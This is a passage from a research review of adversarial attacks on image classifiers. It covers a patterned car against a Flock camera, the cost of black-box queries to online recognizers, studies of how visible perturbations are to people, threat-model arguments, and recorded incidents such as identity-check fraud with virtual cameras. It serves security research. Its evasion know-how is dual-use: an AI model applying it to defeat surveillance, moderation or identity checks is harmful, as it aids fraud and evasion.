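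### A patterned car and a surveillance camera

In August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen presented a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in a computer-generated pattern at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. He had driven the car past a Flock camera with the help of Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars. The pattern is meant to stop the camera's software from registering a vehicle, although the car still appears in the footage. Swearingen said "We proved it was effective", according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

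Carscoops (2026) later described the trial in more detail and reported a less impressive result. With no pattern on the car, the camera's software detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said the camera saves no photograph if this figure is below 75%. When the pattern covered the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

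The pattern is a large change to one object, so it is closer to a patch than to a global perturbation, but it hides nearly everything the detector could use. It even covers the windows, which help make a car recognizable. The published accounts describe no test with plain film over the same surfaces, so there is no way to tell how much the pattern itself contributed. Plain rectangles had already caused many errors in the DevoPatch tests.

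Swearingen told reporters that his program had produced patterns that could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried. The Czech report *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, from Centrum.cz, says that by the project's own account no single pattern reliably defeats all 11. An attacker would therefore need to know or guess which detector a camera uses. The same report notes that the public evidence is one test on one Flock camera, with no raw logs or independent audit. Swearingen also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because he is raising money on Kickstarter for clothing with such patterns, as Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* notes.

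### Uploads, screens and a phone app

None of these products was tested with a faint change to every pixel, which on a road would require control of everything the camera sees. According to Morgulis and colleagues, a group at Tencent's Keen Security Lab set off a Tesla's automatic wipers by showing noise on an electronic display in front of the car. The display gave the group control over much of the picture, but the noise did not have to be faint.

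An online recognition service is a much better target for the global attacker because it accepts image files. The attacker can edit every pixel before uploading, and no printer or lens alters the result. However, the attacker does not have access to the model. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge tried their Boundary Attack, which needs only the top label, on two recognizers sold by the company Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities. They obtained wrong answers with changes that were often hard to see. They tested a small number of pictures in 2017, so their results show that the attack is possible but cannot be used to estimate a success rate for current services.

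Charging for queries is unlikely to protect such a service. At $1.50 per thousand pictures, a Square Attack at ε = 4/255 would need about 650 queries and cost about a dollar, while a typical DevoPatch attack would need 1,350 and cost about two dollars. A provider can defend itself better by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding the scores, or shrinking and recompressing each file before classifying it. But an attacker who can query the service can see how recompression affects the answers and adapt to it.

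The most comparable trial of a patch is by Brown and colleagues, who pointed a third-party phone app at their printed toaster patch. The patch had to be larger to fool the app than to fool VGG16. This may be partly because its colours had not been adjusted, so the trial does not show how much of the difference came from the unknown model and how much from the poor print.

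## Experiments on what people notice

Attack papers usually call changes to every pixel "imperceptible" or "sub-perceptual" and patches "visible", but few test these claims on people. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured their changes by a pixel norm. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had. The rest assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, or gave no reason.

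### Unseen, ignored or harmless to the meaning

The claim that people won't notice an attack can mean three different things:

- **Unseen:** a viewer cannot tell the altered picture from the original.
- **Seen but ignored:** a viewer notices the change but takes it for noise, dirt, graffiti or decoration.
- **Meaning intact:** a viewer still gives the picture its correct label, whatever else they notice.

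A change can meet one of these standards and fail another. The toaster sticker from Brown's group is easy to see and may look odd, but people would still call the banana beside it a banana.

To test whether people can see a change, experimenters can show the original and altered pictures together and make the viewer pick the altered one. A viewer who sees no difference has to guess, and is right half the time. Experimenters can vary the size of the change to find the detection threshold, the size at which viewers reach an agreed score such as 75%. They can also show one picture at a time and ask whether it has been altered. This is closer to ordinary viewing, but a viewer who always answers "altered" will catch every attack, so the detection rate means little without the share of clean pictures that viewers flag. Limiting the viewing time makes either task harder and can reveal effects too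 weak to show up when people look carefully.

The best way to test whether people ignore a change is to ask them if the picture looks natural, without mentioning attacks. To test whether the change preserves the picture's meaning, it is enough to ask what the picture shows. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reported an early test of this second kind, with 349 people and handwritten digits, using an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. In the main test of altered digits, 203 participants labeled the digits correctly 95% of the time.

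### Small norms, large differences

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether a change with a small Lp-norm always preserves a picture's meaning. They recruited 399 people online and showed each person 25 pictures of one kind: unaltered pictures, pictures altered to fool only a network, or pictures altered to fool people as well. The participants chose one of ten labels for each picture.

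The last two kinds had the same norm, or nearly the same for L0. For the digits, a member of the team made the versions meant to fool people by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, a program ran the same attack twice, once keeping the picture's visible structure as close as possible to the original and once pushing it away from the original. The table gives the share of correct answers.

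| Limit on the change | People | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels (digits) | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Two pictures can therefore be equally far from the original by a norm while people recognize only one of them. However, the study allowed large changes. Its L-infinity limit of 0.1 is 25.5/255, about three times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and its L2 limit of 6 is equivalent to changing every value by about 28/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits, so the study does not show that changes within 8/255 can stop people from recognizing an image.

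A change that is hard to see can also have a large norm. Suppose a 224 × 224 colour picture, with a black left half and a white right half, is shifted sideways by one pixel. The 224 pixels along the border flip from one extreme to the other. The L-infinity size is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 size is about 25.9, larger than the 24.3 from changing every value by 16/255. Yet few people would notice the shift without the original to compare. The same shift would change nearly every pixel in a detailed photograph. Sharif and colleagues reproduce two slightly shifted or rotated CIFAR-10 pictures that look much like the originals, although at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each differ.

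*SSTA* (2023) describes an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. More than 20 people had up to 100 seconds to compare each altered picture with the original, and in 89% of answers they said the two were the same.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) gives a similar example with digits. A handwritten 7 and 9 from MNIST can be as close as 3.21 in L2 distance. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an L2 distance of 7, yet digits changed by that amount were still readable in the first fast-gradient-sign experiments.

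### How large a change people can see

Sen and colleagues directly measured how strong a change to an image must be for people to notice it. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step until they could just notice it. They could also step back to the original. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

The median participant noticed the fast gradient sign method's change to the panda when it averaged about 4/255 per pixel value. This threshold varied widely with the kind of change. On the macaw, participants noticed projected gradient descent at a typical change of about 2/255, but noticed a uniform shift of every value towards mid-grey only at about 8.5/255. On the cat, the median threshold for noticing changes to 288 red values was 37 levels when the values were around the eyes and 62 levels when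 they were scattered over the picture. No norm can account for this difference, because a norm depends only on the number and size of the changes. The L3 norm, which lies between L2 and L-infinity, fitted people's answers best, but still poorly.

Four other studies tested fixed values of ε, but only the first described here used attacks on ordinary image classifiers. For *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged bird photographs one at a time. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) used pairs of face photographs, with noise meant to stop image generators from copying a person's face. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested an attack on vision-language models, also with single pictures. *On the Robustness of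 Human Pose Estimation* (2019) tested attacks on networks that locate people's limbs. For that study, 36 people compared pictures side by side and rated the difference from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying).

| Test | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs, share detected | Over 50% | Over 80% | – |
| Face photographs, share of correct answers | 35% | 61% | 88% |
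| Attack on vision-language models, share detected | – | 27% | 42% |
| Attack on pose estimation, mean rating from 1 to 3 | Below 2 | Below 2 | Above 2.5 |

The results at 8/255 range from 27% to over 80%, partly because the tasks differed. Each participant in the bird study saw ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four altered, so they could compare versions from memory and would often have been right just by answering "altered". In the vision-language study, half the pictures were clean. Its participants also became less accurate on clean pictures at 8/255, which suggests they were partly guessing. How noticeable the changes are also depends on the attack. In a second test at 16/255, ten people had to pick the 20 most altered pictures out of 40, and they picked 84% of those made by one attack but about 30% of those made by two others. All 40 pictures were altered, so these percentages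 are useful for comparing the attacks but are not detection rates.

A change of 4/255 is thus close to the limit of what people can see when they look for it, and many viewers can see a change of 16/255. Attacks on robust networks tend to need larger changes, and *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) points out that these leave visible artefacts. People who are not looking for an attack would probably notice less, but all of these studies told participants to look for changes.

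### Distances that follow human judgement

If norms describe perception badly, a better measure might come from a network's own view of the picture. The best-known one is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity; "patch" here just means a piece of an image). It passes both pictures through an image classifier, collects the responses of the internal layers, rescales them so that no layer dominates, and takes the straight-line distance:

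d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

where φ(x) is the full list of rescaled responses to x.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compared LPIPS with people's answers. Online participants saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other picture for a second, and said whether the two were the same. They called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. The test covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. The average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated closely with the share of people who saw a difference (r = 0.94), while the correlation for L2 was considerably weaker. Because these correlations are between averages, they do not show that LPIPS is reliable for a single picture.

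Sen and colleagues had found that distances between a network's internal activations matched human judgement less well than pixel norms did. They used only the last hidden layer, which attacks are designed to change as much as possible while barely changing the visible image. LPIPS also includes earlier layers, which may explain the different result.

Laidlaw and colleagues also used LPIPS in place of ε for adversarial training. On 100 ImageNet categories, the trained classifier correctly classified 32.5% of pictures under the worst of five kinds of attack, compared with 0.5% after L-infinity training and 12.3% after L2 training. The five did not include patches, because a patch can be plainly visible and still leave the picture's meaning intact.

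Newer attacks recolour a picture or redraw it with an image generator, without a norm bound. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) proposes a standard online test for these attacks. It screens out colour-blind participants, who would miss many colour changes, checks that the others understand the task, and has them rate each picture on a slider. *SCOOTER* (2025) compared such ratings with automatic measures. The image-quality score TOPIQ came closest to ranking the attacks as people did, but it gave almost the same score to the attacks people found most and least convincing.

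### Faint changes that sway people

A change that leaves the label intact can still influence people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten networks at once to make the changes more likely to transfer to people. They also added to the front of each network a layer that imitates the blur of human vision away from the centre of gaze. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, then saw flashes of random noise, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

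People made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on clean ones when ε was 32/255, which is large enough to see. Elsayed and colleagues added the same perturbation upside down to other copies to check that the noise was not simply spoiling the picture. People made fewer mistakes on these copies, although the difference was only borderline for spiders and snakes. In a further test at 40/255, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the attacker's label significantly more than half the time in all three groups of pictures.

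*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same brief-viewing data, with an effect size. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial perturbation than with the flipped one (95% confidence interval). When 50 other people classified cats and dogs with no time limit, errors still rose from 8.9% to 13.5%, so part of the effect may come from the perturbation covering useful detail.

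Their main experiments removed the time limit and reduced ε to between 2/255 and 16/255. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Neither answer contradicted the picture's true label, so even a weak influence could affect which one they chose.

| Comparison | People | Choices in the direction the networks predicted |
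|---|---|---|
| More cat-like against less cat-like, both pictures of a cat | 389 | 53–55% |
| Altered towards "cat" against the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55–57% |
| Altered towards "cat" against altered towards another label | 389 | 55–57% |

"Cat" stands for several labels, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals over all four sizes of ε. The bias grew with ε but was already measurable at 2/255. In the last comparison, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time at that size, while a network not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. The effect at 2/255 was about a fifth of the spread between participants (Cohen's d of 0.18 to 0.20), which is small by convention.

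These results suggest that a faint perturbation is not just meaningless noise to people, but they don't show that it makes people misread pictures. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked what a single picture showed, participants made few errors even at 16/255. The bias appeared only when participants had to make a choice that the picture itself could not settle. Both papers suggest that someone might use such perturbations to make a politician's photograph look more or less trustworthy, but neither tested this.

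Researchers disagree about how far people share the networks' errors. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people which label a machine had given to attacked pictures, including some with the small corner patches of Karmon's group, and found that people's answers tended to match the machine's. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this kind of agreement to educated guesses from colour and other superficial features. Agreement fell almost to chance when its experiments controlled the choice of pictures and answer options.

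### Do people notice patches, or mind them?

Only 4.2% of answers identified the patch in Dutta and Zhang's test, but viewers identified the altered picture 94.5% of the time when it came from masked projected gradient descent with a limit of 16/255 per value. A bounded change inside a square can therefore be easy to see, perhaps because its border stands out. Sen and colleagues similarly found that participants noticed a change to a central square of the panda picture at a median of 6 levels, but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5.

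All 28 viewers had a background in machine learning, which should have made them better than most people at spotting attacks. But they could also answer that both pictures looked clean, so the 4.2% measures what they were willing to report. If they had been forced to choose, they would have been right about half the time by guessing, and any higher score would have shown that they saw something.

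People can obviously see ordinary patches, so the important question is whether they find them suspicious. Attack papers mostly rely on assertion to answer it. The eyeglass frames, the graffiti-shaped stickers and the tie-dye patch are all expected to pass for something harmless. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) imagines people remarking on a strange T-shirt and offers logos and cartoon characters as a better disguise. Ji and colleagues describe attacks that imitate rust, snow or shadows as stealthy because such things occur on real signs. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) classes its patches as realistic based on the loss functions used in training.

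*Dynamic Deception* (2026) disguises a patch as a red camellia. Pedestrians would carry the patch, which is meant to make an object detector report a stop sign. A penalty on L2 distance keeps the patch close to a picture of the flower, but L2 distance matches human judgement poorly. The flower was chosen because its colour and structure resemble a stop sign. This resemblance helps the attack but makes the patch more likely to remind people of a stop sign, which the disguise is supposed to avoid.

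Two studies from 2025 asked people about altered traffic signs, though neither used ordinary patches. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), 32 people rated the realism of real signs and three kinds of altered sign on a five-point scale, without knowing which method had produced each picture. The paper's own method imitates natural damage. Heavier damage fooled the classifier more often but made the sign less similar to the clean one.

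*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses an image generator to make pictures that a recognition system identifies as a sign but people do not. In its user study, participants judged whether each picture contained a real sign of the given type and whether it was likely to appear in daily life. The second question measures suspicion without mentioning attacks. 21% of participants saw a real sign in the paper's pictures, compared with 68% for an earlier method whose pictures included the word "STOP". It is hard to call the system's answer an error when most people also see a stop sign.

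In all of these studies, viewers looked at pictures on a screen at a researcher's request. A driver passing a sign at speed has less time to look and other things to attend to. A guard at a door may look for longer and can ask someone to take off their glasses. No researcher in the studies described here put a sticker on a real sign and asked passers-by what they thought of it.

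## Practitioner surveys, incident records and the dispute over realistic attackers

Attack experiments show what an attacker could do, but few examine whether an attacker with something to gain would do it that way. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most papers on defences deal with small, norm-bounded changes that match no particular security problem. One of the five authors, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to invent the fast gradient sign method and disagreed with his co-authors on some points.

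### Five grades of freedom

Gilmer's group sorted attackers by what they may submit to the classifier.

| Grade | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given picture, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given picture, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
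| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise worn past guards and a camera that looks for banned people |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required content | Spam with the advertisement inside an image |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

An attacker limited to indistinguishable or content-preserving changes has to start from a given picture. The other attackers can build their input from scratch, so the size of a change doesn't apply to them.

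The right grade also depends on the people who see the result. Viewers of a pirated match want the attack to succeed, so they will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Guards at a gate are looking for anything odd. When someone posts an intimate photograph to harass the person in it, most viewers aren't helping the attacker or trying to catch them.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need an indistinguishable change, but found no convincing example. They accepted that a subtler change can help, because the attacker can deny it more easily or use it for longer before someone notices. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one.

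### Cheaper ways to the same result

Their best-known example is the stop sign. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works at any distance and in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so designers of driverless cars have to deal with missing signs whether or not anyone attacks.

Other popular examples have similar problems. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets could compute a subtle change to the licence plate, but a person may review the photograph and read the plate correctly. A spray that overexposes the plate, a retractable cover or some fake mud would prevent both the software and the reviewer from reading it. If a cheque is altered so that only the machine reads a larger amount, the payment is easier to reverse than one made through ordinary forgery, because a bank clerk will see that the amount on the cheque differs from the amount paid.

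Gilmer and colleagues also describe the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. The best-defended ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's comparison mislabels 21.2% of unaltered pictures, so an attacker who is free to choose the picture would need about five tries on average. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, which makes this attack easier.

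Goodfellow disagreed in a passage under his own name, arguing that the share of pictures a classifier gets wrong matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find its errors, repeat them and transfer them to other models. The fast gradient sign method directly finds an error on most undefended networks, although such errors make up a tiny share of all possible pictures. He wanted designers to balance accuracy with and without an attacker according to how often they expect one.

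Bunzel's figures allow a rough version of that calculation. On ImageNet, adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on average, and the best defended classifier still gets 62.1% of pictures right under attack. If an undefended classifier gets almost none of the attacked pictures right, the defence reduces total errors when attackers supply more than 8.5/(8.5 + 62.1), or about 12%, of the pictures. Few classifiers face that many attacks, but if an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.14%.

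### The same test for patches

Gilmer and colleagues also apply the stop-sign argument to the stickers of Eykholt's group, which take far more effort and skill than putting a bag over the sign or covering it with a picture of another one. Later tests on cars strengthen their point. Only 2 of 30 sticker combinations hid a sign from a production car, and a bag would presumably have hidden it from every car.

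Patch research avoids one of the objections because it doesn't assume that the attack has to be invisible. A patch is a content-preserving change if people can still tell what the picture shows and a non-suspicious input if it passes for decoration, and there are real examples of both.

A computed patch is worth the effort only where cruder methods fail, for instance where the attacker needs people to keep seeing the object correctly. Knocking down a stop sign affects every driver and soon brings a repair crew, while a sticker might mislead only automated cars and stay up for weeks. Universal patches reduce the effort, since one expert can compute a pattern that anyone can print. Each further attack then costs little more than a sheet of paper, provided that the patch works on the classifier in use, which the transfer experiments give reason to doubt.

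### Reasons to study small changes anyway

An attacker who is allowed to make visible changes can also make invisible ones, so a classifier that fails under changes of 4/255 is also insecure against attackers with more freedom, even if they would prefer other attacks. By this argument, resistance to small changes is a minimum standard. Researchers can also define this standard exactly, because a program can check whether a change stays within ε, while no program can reliably check whether a picture looks suspicious. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the inventors of the fast gradient sign method meant the norm bound as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions to it would work elsewhere.

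The logic is sound, but a classifier that meets the minimum may still fail every harder test. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defended MNIST classifier of the time, which Madry's group had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They repainted the background of each digit without changing the strokes or the pixels next to them, and the classifier had no robustness to this attack. Even a line drawn across the digit at a random angle fooled it after a median of six tries. Wu's group later found a similar weakness in face recognition, where training against small changes made the classifier worse at resisting a 5% patch.

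The standard has also been harder to measure than its supporters hoped. By 2018, three papers had together shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their designers had reported. Certificates and fixed attack suites such as AutoAttack have since made the figures more reliable, which weakens this objection but not the one about generalization.

Small changes are also worth studying when no attacker is involved, because they can show how a network works and where it differs from human vision, as in the experiments of Veerabadran's group. Gilmer and colleagues accept this, and suggest that researchers present such work as a contribution to machine learning rather than security. Goodfellow added in a footnote that basic research of this kind may later help security too.

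The most practical argument for studying faint changes is that people as well as machines examine some pictures. If a person would stop a visibly altered picture, the attacker has to make the change too faint to notice. How often attackers face such a check depends on the setting.

### Who controls the picture and who is watching

| Setting | What the attacker controls | Who sees the picture | Freedom |
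|---|---|---|---|
| Photo upload under moderation | The whole file | The audience, and moderators if someone reports it | Content-preserving |
| Medical scan | The stored file, if the attacker works there | A doctor, perhaps later an auditor | Close to indistinguishable |
| Identity check with a guard | The attacker's own face and clothes | The guard | Non-suspicious |
| Identity check over the internet | The video feed | Often nobody at the time | Almost unconstrained |
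| Unattended camera | The attacker's own face, clothes or car | Nobody at the time, perhaps a reviewer later | Unconstrained or non-suspicious |

Someone who uploads a forbidden photograph can edit every pixel, as the global attacker needs to, but has no reason to keep the changes faint. The audience doesn't mind a border or a sticker in the corner, and a moderator who looks at the photograph will recognize and remove it, however subtle the change. The minimum-standard argument does apply here, because a filter that misses faintly altered pictures will not stop people who are willing to alter them heavily. The attacker probably lacks the classifier's weights and may get few queries. Gilmer and colleagues note that a site might ban an account after its first forbidden upload.

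Attacks on medical images come closest to requiring an invisible change. A clinic employee might want diagnostic software to find a disease on a healthy patient's scan so that an insurer pays for treatment. The scan has to match the patient, so the employee must start with that patient's real scan, and a visible patch would raise questions. Changing each pixel by a few intensity levels would meet both conditions.

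However, a doctor who reads the scan will see a healthy patient and disagree with the software. The fraud works only if the people involved check that the scan looks genuine and leave the diagnosis to the software. This problem applies to the argument about human review in general, because an invisible change doesn't alter what the picture means to people and so can't mislead a reviewer who judges the content. An employee with access to the file might also find it easier to swap the scan or edit the report.

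An attacker at a staffed gate cannot change every pixel of the camera's picture but can wear something, such as the eyeglass frames that Sharif's group designed for this kind of case. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a good prosthetic disguise would be a better choice because it would also fool the guard. Glasses that fool only the machine would fail if the guard compared the visitor with the photograph the system had matched.

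In an online identity check, the applicant supplies the video and can replace the whole face, so they don't need a faint change to every pixel or a patch.

Patch attacks are best suited to unattended cameras, because the attacker controls one object in the scene and nobody is there to ask about an odd pattern. Simply covering part of the face may not be enough, though. Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that face recognition uses information from the entire face and still works when the most important parts are hidden. They therefore painted the whole face, with modest results on real people.

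### What attackers have been seen to do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics, so security staff have given little priority to defences against adversarial examples. The idea came from a research seminar in July 2022, where participants from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

The group looked for counterexamples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate the websites of well-known brands to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector returned uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which went to human analysts. (NIST's summary of the case gives the number as 4,600.)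 Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small part of the rest by hand and collected 100 pages that used evasive tricks. According to NIST, these were simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

This is the best evidence available on real attacks against an image classifier, but the sample contains only pages for which the detector's result was uncertain. An attack with many gradient steps often produces a wrong classification with high confidence, and a page misclassified this way would have passed as harmless without reaching an analyst.

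The other two case studies concern the effort that attacks require. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, and the first ones are meant to block attacks at scale, including attacks that need many queries. Few events reach the deep-learning models at the end. The attacker has to pass every layer and gets no immediate feedback. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team was the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so an attack with few queries can still take a lot of human work. Research papers seldom measure that work. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

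An attacker can be dangerous without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies to Apruzzese's group that an attacker could make random changes and keep whichever works best. The Square Attack does much the same with images.

Phishing is also a real case where an attacker has to fool a machine and a person with the same picture. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people pages that had evaded a detector in use, and some of the pages fooled most participants. Victims never see the page before the phisher's changes, so it has to look plausible but need not match an original. Gilmer's group calls this kind of input non-suspicious.

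The closest criminal example of a small change to every pixel also comes from phishing. Push Security's *Visual obfuscation*, an entry in the security company's catalogue of phishing techniques, says that a blur over the page or a colour shift too small for people to notice can defeat software that compares screenshots. It describes attackers who automatically vary layouts, logos and colours, which they can do without knowing the detector's weights. The entry is weak evidence of how often criminals use invisible colour shifts, because the first example it lists is a phishing kit that randomizes page titles.

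### Counting the recorded cases

NIST places both attacks under evasion, its term for altering the input of a trained model, and classifies evasion mainly by the attacker's knowledge rather than by how much of the picture changes. Under white-box attacks, it lists norm-bounded methods as "optimization-based" and the eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers as "physically realizable". Universal perturbations have their own entry. A patch pasted into a digital file therefore has no obvious place in the taxonomy. NIST considers adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification the three most resilient classes of defence. It doesn't list the masking defences that give the best guarantees against patches as a separate class.

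NIST also describes several real cases and draws on ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the non-profit organization MITRE. ATLAS is small, with 31 accepted case studies in 2025 according to Trend Micro, a security company that contributed one, and 42 by early 2026 according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Many do not involve images. The NIST report mentions ATLAS cases about malware detectors and email filters, and *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) covers incidents with an AI agent.

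The table lists the cases from these sources in which someone tried to fool a system that classifies images or faces.

| Case | Kind | What the system was shown | Computed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax system, from 2018 | Crime | Generated video of a face | None |
| ID.me identity checks, late 2020 | Attempted fraud | Masks, deepfakes, pictures of other people | None reported |
| ID.me, New Jersey case, 2022 | Alleged fraud | Wigs and fake driver's licences | None |
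| Phishing pages, July 2022 | Crime | Cropped, masked or blurred images | None found |
| Commercial face identification service, 2020 | Exercise by MITRE | Physical countermeasures | Possibly localized |
| Identity checks by phone, 2025 | Demonstration by the company iProov | Deepfake video | None |

None of the four crimes or alleged crimes is known to have involved a computed perturbation of either kind. Of the two demonstrations, only MITRE's exercise may have used one, and its attack was physical, so the perturbation would have been localized. Swearingen's patterned car also demonstrated a large local change. Two of the 139 practitioners in a survey described below reported image errors in autonomous vehicles, but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

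The crimes were substantial even without such methods. NIST reports more than 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me, which verified people claiming unemployment benefits in the United States. The New Jersey case was part of a $2.5 million fraud. In China, two people used a virtual camera, a program that feeds prepared video to an app as if it came from the phone's lens, and collected $77 million through fake invoices. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, files the Chinese case under "Adversarial Example". PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS record, shows that the attackers presented a generated video, so anyone counting incidents by category would mistake the case for a perturbation attack.

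ATLAS now marks how far each technique has got in practice, and Cunningham (2026) describes a new filter for this. According to PromptRiskDB, ATLAS lists the use of consumer hardware as "realized" because of the Chinese case. It lists physical countermeasures only as "demonstrated", citing MITRE's exercise. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that iProov's team passed identity checks in a test environment, so that case is also a demonstration.

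The result changes somewhat if perturbations don't have to be computed. A wig or a mask is a large change to one region, and the formula for the localized attacker doesn't restrict where the new pixels come from. By that looser standard, criminals do make localized changes, using ordinary objects instead of optimized patterns.

### What practitioners report

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), an early interview study by Kumar and colleagues, covered 28 organizations. All said that the security of their AI systems mattered, but only six were ready to assign staff to defending against adversarial attacks.

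*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. Of these, 24 (17.3%) had seen someone circumvent an AI system, but only five described an attack on the machine learning itself. Three of the five described evasion. In one case, job seekers spammed a recruiting system, and the other two were doubtful cases involving vehicle errors. Practitioners who considered evasion irrelevant to their work mostly said attackers could not reach the input data, the attack did not fit their use of AI, or nobody would gain enough from it.

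In a larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about one AI project each, including what outsiders could access.

| Access for outsiders | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Enough for a white-box evasion attack | 4.1% |
| Enough for a black-box evasion attack | 34.6% |
| No queries | 36.5% |
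| Fewer than 100 queries | about 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 queries | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 queries | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 queries | 1.1% |
| Unlimited queries | about 15.5% |

The white-box assumption behind most of the digital experiments thus holds for about one project in 25. Of the 11 published black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared, eight needed 100 to 1,000 queries, which few projects allow. The Square Attack at 4/255 and the patch search by Croce's group fall in or near this range, and DevoPatch needs more than 1,000. All three would fail against a limit of 100, but would work against the 24% of projects that allow at least 1,000 queries or set no limit, if those projects used similar image classifiers.

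More than half of the survey respondents worked with inputs of at most 1,000 numbers, far fewer than an ordinary photograph contains. The figures for access therefore describe AI projects in general and may not hold for image classifiers.

The survey could also understate what outsiders can do, for two reasons. First, almost half of respondents (48.1%) took a model from a third party and trained it further. An attacker who guesses which model they started from can download it and use it as a substitute for the target. It is probably a much closer match than a network chosen at random. Second, a camera in a public place accepts input from anyone who walks past, even if its owner would say that outsiders cannot query the model.

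### Attacks that nobody would report

Victims can report only the attacks they notice. A successful faint change leaves a wrong label on a picture that looks normal, and the owner will probably take it for an ordinary mistake, so the absence of such cases from the records is weak evidence that they don't happen. A sticker on a sign stays where people can find it, so the absence of reported patch attacks is somewhat better evidence that they are rare, though someone still has to recognize the sticker as an attack. Companies may also keep quiet about attacks they discover. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, 2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and still counted only 32 AI security incidents of all kinds.

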